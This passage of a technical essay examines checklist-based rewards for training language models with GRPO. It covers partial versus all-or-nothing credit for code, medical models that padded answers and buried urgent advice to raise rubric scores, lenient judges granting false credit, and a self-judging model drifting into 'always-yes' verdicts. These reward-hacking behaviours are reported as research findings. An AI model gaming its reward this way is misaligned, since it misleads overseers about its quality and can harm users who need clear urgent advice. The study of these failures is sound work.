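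Suppose only one in twenty attempts at the full poem succeeds, and a group of eight contains four such attempts and four poems that ignore the letter rule. In 81% of such groups, no poem is complete. Any beta above 0 then encourages the poems that ignore the rule at full strength, because the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards. Without that division, it would still encourage them, but in proportion to beta. With a beta of 0, these groups leave the model unchanged, so it can keep attempting the full poem until one attempt succeeds.

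### Evidence from unit tests

Programmers have long split correctness into parts that a machine can check. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the correct one, so a set of tests works like a checklist with an exact judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scoring code both with all-or-nothing rewards and with partial credit.

In 2025 Luo, Tan and colleagues at Agentica and Together AI trained the open model DeepCoder-14B-Preview with an all-or-nothing reward. *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a summary of the work, reports that a program had to pass the problem's 15 hardest tests, ranked by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* says they refused partial credit to prevent reward hacking. VentureBeat's *deepcoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14b open model* says the aim was to keep the model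 from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. A program that prints three memorised answers would earn 3/15 under partial credit and nothing under the all-or-nothing reward.

DeepCoder solved 60.6% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated coding benchmark, up from 53.0% for its starting model. The strict reward can therefore work, though partial credit might have done as well or better. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a later open model trained with the same all-or-nothing rule, on problems with hundreds of tests each on average. If a judge that misses 13% of met items had to check that many, it would almost never pass a response that met them all, but a sound test doesn't fail a correct program.

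Three later experiments compared the two rewards. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) favours partial credit. Its model scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench when the reward was the share of tests passed and 59.2 when it was all-or-nothing. The paper also cites a higher average reward during training as evidence for partial credit, but the same programs would always score at least as high under partial credit as under the all-or-nothing reward.

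In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid reward close to a beta of 0.1. A program that passed every test earned 1.1, one that passed some earned 0.1 times the fraction it passed, and one that passed none earned −0.1. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 problems, using three sets of tests.

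| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench, all-or-nothing | LiveCodeBench, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.41 | 66.30 |
| New tests, filtered for validity | 67.84 | 68.39 |
| New tests, unfiltered | 66.02 | 67.21 |

Each gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the gains fit the argument about faulty items. The hybrid helped most with the unfiltered tests, about 30% of which the filter would have rejected, and least with the filtered ones. Zhang and colleagues checked tests by hand and found that even after filtering, about 10% were invalid and could fail correct programs. If one of a problem's 40 tests fails every correct program, the strict reward for those programs is 0, while the share of tests passed falls only to 39/40.

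Varying the partial credit from 0.05 to 0.20 made little difference, but setting it to zero clearly lowered the score. This is roughly what we would expect from GRPO's rescaling, although the −0.1 reward for passing no tests keeps the size of the partial credit from cancelling out exactly.

The most careful comparison, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), came out against partial credit. Li, Liu and colleagues trained three models with each reward and kept everything else the same. They used GRPO and, for one model, also RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread. The table gives the percentage of 403 test problems solved in one try and in at least one of 16 tries.

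| Model and algorithm | One try: all-or-nothing | One try: share of tests | 16 tries: all-or-nothing | 16 tries: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one try, the two rewards are nearly tied, except on Qwen3-4B. With 16 tries, the all-or-nothing reward scores higher in every comparison, though a two-point lead is only about eight problems. Partial credit sped up early learning under GRPO. The effect was weaker under RLOO, and Li and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified the partial credit by dividing by the spread of rewards. The early advantage also didn't last. Training on the share of tests passed for the first third of the run, then on the all-or-nothing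 reward, ended at 40.6 and 57.8, practically the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

To see why the extra signal didn't help, they took 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 programs passed every test. After one small update with the share of tests passed as the reward, a known correct program was barely more probable. When they added a correct program to the group, the probability clearly rose with either reward. They tracked only one correct program per problem, so they could have missed progress towards a different solution.

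They also had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that needed a small fix and those with the wrong approach. In one problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program much closer to the solution passed fewer because of a bug. Of the 318 problems with both kinds of program, 116 had a program with the wrong approach that passed more tests than any fixable one. In 225 of the 392 problems, the update encouraged at least one program with the wrong approach and discouraged at least one fixable program. These counts depend on a language model's labels, but they suggest that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to correct.

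The fraction passed may be a better measure for checklists than for programs. A program's tests mostly check the same algorithm, and if that algorithm is wrong, the whole problem is still unsolved even if 84% of the tests pass. The items on the Paris checklist are separate requirements, and response B would meet all of them if the model replaced one word. The poem that ignores the letter rule is more like the brute-force program, since meeting the last requirement could mean rewriting every line.

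## How easy requirements make up for the one that matters

The poem about Paris that ignores the letter rule misses one hard requirement but still gets three quarters of the reward for meeting the other three. Making up for a missed item by meeting others is called compensation. A weighted sum always allows it because each item met adds a fixed amount to the reward, its share of the total weight, however hard it is to meet. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care may earn the same reward as reminding them to stay hydrated.

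### One hard item and seven easy ones

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the checklist has eight items of equal weight. The hard one requires the answer to make clear when this baby needs urgent care. The other seven ask for routine advice, such as giving fluids or taking the temperature again. At first the model writes short answers that meet the hard item half the time and each easy item 40% of the time. Here is what it would earn for several changes, with a perfect judge:

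| Answers | Hard item met | Each easy item met | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, as at the start | 50% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Short, with better decisions | 90% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Long list of advice that buries the decision | 10% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Long list of advice, decision as clear as before | 50% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Long list of advice, with better decisions | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

Better decisions add 0.05 to the reward. A long list of advice adds 0.39, even if only one answer in ten still makes the urgent part clear. If each easy item has a weight of 1, burying the decision in such a list raises the reward unless the hard item's weight exceeds 8.75, which is more than half of the checklist's total weight.

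Whether training reaches the last row depends on which items it improves first and whether improving those makes the others harder to improve.

### The multitask problem in economics

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

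In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and how hard the work is depends only on the total. The worker gives the next hour to whichever task pays more for it, and works on both only if they pay equally. If the employer can't measure one of the tasks, that task pays nothing, so with any bonus for the other, the worker gives the unmeasured task no attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best contract of the kind they consider is a fixed wage with no bonus, assuming that people will do some work willingly without one. GRPO has no counterpart to the fixed wage, because a group of equal rewards provides no learning signal.

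That argument applies directly when a checklist leaves out something important. Compensation adds a second case, in which the checklist includes the important item and the judge checks it correctly, but equal weights give easy items as much credit as hard ones.

A language model has no effort to save, so "difficulty" needs another meaning here. In training, an item is cheap if the model already meets it some of the time. Suppose a separate parameter controls the log-odds of meeting each item. If p is the current chance of meeting an item, the average update changes that parameter in proportion to

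```
weight × p × (1 − p)
```

For an item that the model meets 40% of the time, this is 0.24 times the weight. For an item met 2% of the time, it is 0.02 times the weight, a twelfth as much. The model therefore learns the easy items first, but it would eventually learn the hard one too. Unequal difficulty can explain why a model is slow to learn the requirement that matters. For the model to become worse at that requirement than it was before training, the easy items must also interfere with it, as the long list does in the table.

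### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such a decline. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of checklists, using a weighted sum as the reward. ByteDance's Doubao-mini gave the verdicts. They ran the training three times with different random seeds and tested the models on HealthBench with two measures:

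- Rubric coverage is the score on the checklist that HealthBench supplies for each conversation. Published work usually reports this one.
- Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of items, written by physicians, about whether the response makes the right decision for this user. One asks whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

The researchers used neither set in training. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both. In HealthBench's test of graders, the model's agreement with physicians (balanced F1) was 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65.

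Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness ended between 24.3 and 28.4 in all three runs, so chance differences between runs don't explain the fall. It also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested the model every 50 updates, more than half of the loss came in the first 50 of 300 updates.

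The answers also became about four times as long, from an average of 3,000 characters to 11,700. For "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' items. One of those items was to avoid an emergency referral so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. In another case, the model wrote 2,165 characters before it advised calling 911.

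The starting model was not a good medical adviser either. Its short, cautious answers missed most of the items on HealthBench's checklists, so 54.1 is better read as the model's score before training made it much worse than as a goal.

### What the reward pays for

If the reward itself creates the incentive, the incentive should be visible before any training. The researchers edited the starting model's answers to 300 medical cases in several ways and measured how the training reward changed on a 100-point scale.

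| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant content that no item asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

The paraphrase shows roughly how much the reward changes when nothing important in the answer does. By that standard, deleting the key advice barely lowers the reward. If the effects are additive, an answer that loses its key advice but names one more item gains 6.4 points.

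RubricHub's medical checklists have around 30 items, so an item of average weight is worth a little over 3 points. Naming an item raised the score by about twice that, perhaps because several items overlap. Deleting the key advice lowered it by less than a third of that. Either the rest of the answer still satisfied most of the relevant items, or the judge passed them anyway.

One of the training checklists shows how easy some items are to satisfy. A user who was in a car accident asks what could be causing neck and abdominal pain. Listing concrete warning signs is worth 10 points, while repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident is worth 8. The researchers sorted the 32 items into four groups, and the group about recognising an emergency accounts for 59 of the 233 points. An answer that failed every item in that group could still earn 75% of the reward.

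Real content produced the largest gain in the test, three times the gain from naming an item. The reward therefore increases not just with empty name-dropping but also with sound medical information that the user doesn't need. Enough of this information can make the necessary advice hard to find.

### Other explanations for the fall

The researchers then tried to rule out other causes by changing one thing at a time. The KL penalty in the table below is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a higher coefficient makes it stronger.

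| Training run | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical items' weights tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty, 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| KL penalty, 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty, 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

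Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so cutting very long answers to long ones doesn't help. Length could still affect appropriateness, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's. The only run in the table with answers near the starting model's length is also the only one with high appropriateness.

A strong KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, restored most of the lost appropriateness. The researchers attribute this to the model having almost stopped learning, and its answers did stay close to the original ones. But it still kept about a third of the coverage gain. A moderate penalty of 0.01 kept slightly less of that gain and barely improved appropriateness, which was 27.9.

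Appropriateness scores fell under all three evaluation judges, but by different amounts. They dropped from 54.1 to 26.0 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 33.7 to 14.4 under GPT-5.6-luna, and only from 78.0 to 69.8 under Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge. Doubao-mini was the judge in every training run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline a stricter training judge would have prevented. Mahmoud and colleagues did vary the training judge in their experiments at Scale AI, and the stronger one roughly halved the decline in overall quality.

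RubricHub also publishes example answers, each the best of six by checklist score. A model trained to imitate them scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the starting model, and 35.1 on HealthBench's ordinary checklists, compared with 31.9 for the model trained on the weighted sum. So high coverage doesn't require poor decisions. This is a limited test of the training data, though, because a model that imitates answers also picks up the judgment of whoever or whatever wrote them.

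The researchers tripled the weight of the items they tagged as critical (13.5% of all items), removed formatting and duplicate items from the score, and gave items about needless tests a negative weight. If all items started with equal weights, the critical ones then held about 38% of the positive weight. Appropriateness still ended at 25.3. The increase may have been too small. In the worked example, the hard item needed more than half the weight. It's also possible that much of what the physicians wanted wasn't on the checklist, in which case no weight could have helped.

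### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The same kind of training had very different effects in other subjects. The researchers trained a separate model for each subject and scored its responses to 200 prompts on four general requirements: put the main request first, adapt to the user's situation, include only useful material, and distinguish well-supported claims from uncertain ones. They also repeated the edit test on each subject's checklists.

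| Subject | Change in appropriateness after training | Reward for naming an item | Reward for added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine checklists reward both edits the most, and medicine has the largest fall, as the incentive argument predicts. The other subjects don't fit the prediction. Science fell more than dialogue, although its checklists reward both edits less. Many science items require something like a derivation, which a model can't satisfy just by mentioning one, and 195 of 300 attempts to do so left the reward unchanged. The researchers attribute the fall in science to added content alone.

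The writing results are harder to explain. The writing checklists reward added content almost as much as the medical ones do, yet the trained model improved. The researchers leave the question open. A simple possibility is that users often want a longer story or essay, whereas a worried parent needs one instruction quickly. If so, the damage would depend on the task as well as on what the checklist rewards.

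Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of its checklist's length and weights. The science checklists average 7.5 items and include negative weights, while the others average 27 to 32 items, all with positive weights.

### Checklists that leave out what to avoid

Four months before this study, Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal and explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical checklists, also from RubricHub, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it had the checklist, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't.

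The judges who worked without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists give too much weight to what an answer should include and too little to what it should avoid. The facts an answer should contain are easy to list, but nobody can anticipate every way it might mislead or ramble. They had a language model classify 12,956 items. Items that reward the presence of something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", held 90.2% of the weight, while items that require the absence of errors or other undesirable content held 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items met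 rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of absence items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

They call this evidence correlational. They trained once per setting and didn't test whether adding or reweighting absence items would help. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and they link the smaller drop to HealthBench's more balanced checklists. But they tested the same model, which hadn't been trained on those checklists, and the judges rating quality didn't see them either, so the smaller drop more likely comes from the different prompts.

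### Testing one explanation against the other

If the damage comes from easy requirements making up for the one that matters, combining the verdicts differently should help, even with the wording of every item unchanged. Adding missing items should help if their absence is the cause, even when the verdicts are still combined in a weighted sum.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports both tests, and the two repairs worked about equally well. Grouping the original items so that every item in a group had to hold raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Keeping the weighted sum and adding one item raised it to 34.2 without lowering coverage. The new item required the response to answer what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Each repair recovered about 30% of the loss, so neither explanation can account for all of it.

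The result for the added item needs some caution. The item covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' items, so training on it is close to training on the test. It also had a large weight, between a fifth and a half of the original checklist's total. And the training judge applied it crudely. The judge failed 54.0% of the starting model's answers on this item. Adding checklist terms to those answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, so the item did more to discourage padding than to keep the decision in the answer.

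The two explanations are compatible and partly depend on each other. A model can earn reward for extra material because the item scores are added together, and it avoids a penalty because no item forbids padding. If an item did forbid padding, a model rewarded by a weighted sum could break that rule and make up the lost points with two more facts. Combining the added item with ProRubric, the study's own method of grouping and rewriting items, brought appropriateness to 43.1, still 11 points below the starting model.

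Mahmoud and colleagues' figures also fit the idea that training first improves the items that are easiest to meet. The share of items met rose by 34.9 percentage points for safety disclaimers, 23.4 for mentions of a topic, 18.1 for lists of examples, and 12.5 for specific factual statements. A model can attach the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer, but it has to know a specific fact to state it. Style items are an exception, rising by only 5.7 points, though the model already met more than half of them at the start.

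### When judges disagree about the better answer

The claim that the trained models answer worse depends partly on which judge compares the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare about 300 pairs of answers per subject without a checklist. It counted a preference only if the judge kept it when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers starting / trained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers starting / trained model |
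|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 136 / 71 | 229 / 16 |
| Science | 3 / 262 | 151 / 15 |
| Dialogue | 45 / 138 | 81 / 99 |
| Writing | 0 / 292 | 4 / 266 |

In medicine, both judges prefer the starting model, as did all three of Scale AI's judges. In dialogue, both prefer the trained model even though its appropriateness score fell by 7.1 points, so a lower appropriateness score doesn't always mean a worse answer overall.

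The judges' instructions may have influenced these preferences. Both studies told judges to count unnecessary length against an answer, and Scale AI also told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they make judges more likely to prefer the model that gives shorter answers.

The judges disagreed most about the science answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own judgments seem inconsistent. It preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, but when it scored the answers it had preferred on whether they included only useful material, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the starting model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Neither study asked doctors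 or scientists to choose between the answers.

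## How training exploits a judge that accepts partly met requirements

A weighted sum lets a model make up for a missed item by meeting others. A lenient judge also lets it make up for a missed part of an item by meeting another part. Suppose the checklist for the baby's fever asks, "Does the answer tell the parent to call a doctor and say which signs make the call urgent?" An answer that ends with "please consult your doctor" meets only the first half, but if the judge passes it, it gets full credit for the item.

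A lenient yes is worse than ordinary partial credit. If the two halves were separate items and the judge made no mistakes, the answer would earn half the credit and could earn the rest by listing the signs. After a lenient yes, the answer already has full credit for the item, so listing the signs would earn nothing more. An all-or-nothing reward doesn't help, because it multiplies the same verdicts.

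Suppose an item requires a response to tell the parent to call a doctor and to list the signs. The judge passes the item 90% of the time when the response does both, 80% when it only tells the parent to call, and 10% when it does neither. Telling the parent to call then raises the chance of credit by 70 points, and listing the signs adds another 10. Taking the majority of nine independent votes raises the 90% and 80% pass rates to 99.9% and 98%, so listing the signs adds only 2 points. Averaging over a longer checklist doesn't remove a systematic error either.

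Judges can lean heavily towards answering yes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers from it. GPT-4o-mini answered yes and Claude answered no on 41.5% of items, while the reverse happened on 2.5%.

Training also makes such errors more frequent than they were among the starting model's answers, even if the judge doesn't change, because answers that meet only the easy half of a requirement earn reward and become more common.

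### A weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, on medical or science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) or GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge). Every 25 updates, the training judge and the panel of three frontier models graded the current model's answers to 300 test prompts.

They looked only at newly credited items, which the training judge passed at one checkpoint and had failed at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

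```
exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel judges fail
                    / weight of all newly credited items
```

If the training judge newly passes ten equally weighted items and all three panel judges fail four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

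By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for items that all three panel judges considered unmet. With the same judge and prompts, the rate for the larger Qwen2.5-14B and 32B models also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The level of the rate is harder to interpret than the rise. Even a model that had stopped learning would have a rate above zero, because its answers vary between checkpoints and the judge will wrongly pass some items that it failed before. Part of the rise may also come from real improvements becoming rarer. The panel's score for the medical model went from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250 and then slipped to 0.36. When there are fewer real improvements, false passes make up a larger share of the new credit even if their number doesn't grow.

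Scores from outside the training set-up are better evidence of harm. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates, then fell to 0.277 by update 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. The weak judge therefore still taught the model something useful, and the later decline cost about a fifth of the gain. (The paper says a quarter, but its own scores work out to 19%.)

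Some of the 15–21% under the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes, since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical experts about as well as the panel members did. GPT-4o-mini was only about four points behind GPT-OSS-120B on macro-F1, yet it gave roughly seven times as many wrong credits during training. The expert comparison used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against these judges, so it may have missed the kinds of answers on which the weaker judge fails.

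The weak judge's score gave no warning, because it was highest at or near the end of every run. Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint would, but it is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a test that needs no judge. They put the checklist in the model's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the checklist. If training is working, the model learns to write such answers without the checklist, and the difference shrinks. When the model was trained with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 updates of the panel's highest score.

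In this test, the starting model scored 0.75 with the panel when the medical checklist was in its prompt, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without the checklist. The starting model could already meet most of the requirements but needed them listed in the prompt.

### What the judges let through

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write one sentence for each of 53,447 wrong credits, explaining why the training judge had made the mistake. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples below illustrate these types using the question about the baby's fever.

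| Type of failure | Share | What the item requires | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound item | 36.0% | Advice to call a doctor, and the signs that make it urgent | Only the advice to call a doctor |
| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | A warning against aspirin | A recommendation of paracetamol, with no mention of aspirin |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The temperature at which to seek care | Instructions for taking a temperature |

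In most failures of the first type, the item required both of two conditions and the answer met only one. Counting errors, such as accepting two examples when the item asked for three, were only about 3% of the total. The second type includes cases where the answer makes the main claim but leaves out a required reason or qualification.

The grading instructions told the judge to fail an item if any part of it was missing, except where the item only listed examples after words like "such as", but the judge evidently still accepted partly met items. Grading the whole checklist in one call, as the judge did, probably wasn't the cause, because grading items one at a time changed its agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

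The mix of failures hardly differed between the two judges, the two subjects, or early and late training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness lies in checklist judging itself rather than in any one model. The similarity could also come partly from the method, since the same two models described and sorted all the failures.

### Credit for nothing

The judge sometimes passes an item even when the required content is missing altogether. *MetaRubric* describes a patient who asks how often to attend checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One item requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, yet the judge passes the item. The paper calls this vacuous credit, which empty assurances and general safety advice can also earn.

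To test how much the verdicts depend on the required content, the researchers had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had passed during training, each in two ways. One edit deleted everything that helped meet a particular item and kept the general statements, and the other did the reverse. The judges then graded that item again.

| Judge | Still passes without the required content | Still passes without general statements |
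|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the content an item required lowered GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by only 11 points more than deleting filler did. These figures aren't ordinary false-pass rates, because the test began with items the judge had already passed, including any it had passed wrongly, and a model made the edits, which may have left traces of the required content. Even so, an answer that omits the content will often score as high as one that includes it, and the reward then can't be used to train the model to include it.

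As a remedy, MetaRubric asks the judge for three scores per item instead of one verdict. They rate whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether the required information or action is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The item gets the lowest of the three scores. The answer about the stent might get a generous score for satisfying the requirement, but it should get zero for presence because it never asks where the patient lives. However, the same judge gives all three scores, so if it misses an omission in one, it may miss it in the others.

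MetaRubric therefore adds a check that doesn't rely on this judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads only the answer and takes a multiple-choice test on facts the answer should contain. The method also trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and revises item wordings and weights during training.

On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.83 before training, 10.56 after ordinary GRPO and 13.02 with MetaRubric. Removing MetaRubric's extra evidence checks lowered its score by 1.22 points, about half its lead over ordinary GRPO. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, scored 13.28 without MetaRubric's reward. On Qwen3-8B, MetaRubric scored higher, 10.34 to 9.72. Each result comes from one training run, so these small differences don't show which method is better.

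### Leaving out random items

Rubric Dropout keeps the lenient judge but changes which of its verdicts count. At each update, it drops a random share of a prompt's checklist items from the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 responses to the prompt lose the same items, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge grades the full checklist anyway, so the method requires no extra compute. It is meant to stop a shortcut that satisfies one item, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, from earning reward at every update.

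Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to benchmark prompts outside the training data. Without dropout, the score Claude gave the 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The results for the 8B models are below, in percent. "Late" is the mean over updates 400 to 600, and "false credit" is the share of items that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude failed in that period.

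| Items dropped | Medicine: best | Medicine: late | Medicine: false credit | Science: best | Science: late | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. The best scores with and without dropout are close, and a model trained without it but stopped at its best checkpoint would beat every late average in the table. Finding that checkpoint requires a better judge or a test like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose, so dropout is most useful to someone who has neither. Dropout also leaves most of the false credit in place, especially in medicine.

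Yang and colleagues' analysis gives part of the reason. Before GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, dropout multiplies the expected advantage of every response by the share of items kept. On average, the reward still favours the same responses, including those that exploit the judge, but it becomes noisier. If each item has a 50% chance of being dropped, a lead that rests on one item disappears in half the updates, whereas a lead spread over four disappears in one in sixteen. Training should therefore reinforce a trick that satisfies a single item less steadily than it reinforces broad improvement.

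Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, but it has an obvious weakness, because saying when a feverish baby needs urgent care may also satisfy only one item, while a template with headings and disclaimers can satisfy several. The measurements are more encouraging. With half the items dropped, the 8B medical model met 44.0% of the items about adapting to the user's context, compared with 31.3% without dropout, and its score on communication items hardly changed.

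The benefit of dropout varies a great deal between runs. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with 50% dropout, and the late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. They ran every other setting once. At 8B in science, the lead of 7 points is larger than the difference between the two 4B runs and lasted through two full passes over the training data. Dropping about 60% of the items, which they tried only on the 8B medical model, gave a slightly lower score than no dropout.

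### When the model judges itself

In these experiments the judge stayed fixed, so the model could raise its reward only by changing its answers. Dash and colleagues also tried having the model judge its own responses, which saves running a second model. The same parameters then produce both the responses and the verdicts, so an update can raise the measured reward either by making good responses more probable or by making the model more likely to answer yes when it judges. Only the first is an improvement, and the two can't be told apart from the reward alone.

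Without safeguards, the second effect dominated. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 within 400 updates while the measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, because the judge drifts towards passing nearly every item in every response. At the end of that drift, all rewards are equal, so GRPO has no signal to learn from. The damage happens earlier, while the rewards still differ but depend less and less on whether the response meets the items.

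A judge that shares parameters with the model being trained also shares its blind spots, so it may be too confident when judging the responses that the model most readily produces. But a poor judge alone doesn't seem to cause the collapse, because IFEval scores hardly changed when Dash and colleagues used the starting model as a separate judge.

The training combined several safeguards. The model votes more than once on each item. It also practises judging on examples with known answers, and on its own recent responses when its votes are clear enough to serve as labels. A penalty lowers the probability of a yes on items from responses that the judge hasn't passed in full.

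This penalty is blunt. If a response meets seven of eight items, the seven correct yes verdicts can count against the judge as well. That may be why a weaker penalty worked better:

| Training for 100 updates | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.89 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Own recent responses added | 76.27 |
| 8 votes instead of 3 | 77.02 |

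The best version gained 3.1 points. With checklists from the same source but GPT-OSS-20B as a separate judge, the gain was 8.5 points after 200 updates. Each step in the table is smaller than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a score on 541 prompts, so the contribution of each safeguard is uncertain. The runs also lasted only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would hold for 400 updates. The safeguards also need examples with reliable labels, which are easy to produce for rules that a program can check but much harder for medical advice.

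### Splitting compound items

Partly met compound items are the largest group of failures, so an obvious fix is to split them. Dash and colleagues list "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" as a badly written item for the Paris prompt. Splitting it into two questions would make it harder for the judge to overlook a missing bullet. For the fever question, the judge would assess the call to the doctor and the warning signs separately.

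But after a compound item is split, each half earns credit separately. Whether splitting is better depends on how often the judge passes the compound item when only the easy half is present. The following calculation again uses GPT-OSS-20B's sensitivity and specificity on single items (0.873 and 0.717). It assumes that these rates also apply to the compound item when both halves are present or both are missing, and to each half after the split. The checklist has eight items of equal weight, so splitting one makes nine.

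| | Reward for the easy half | Extra reward for adding the hard half |
|---|---|---|
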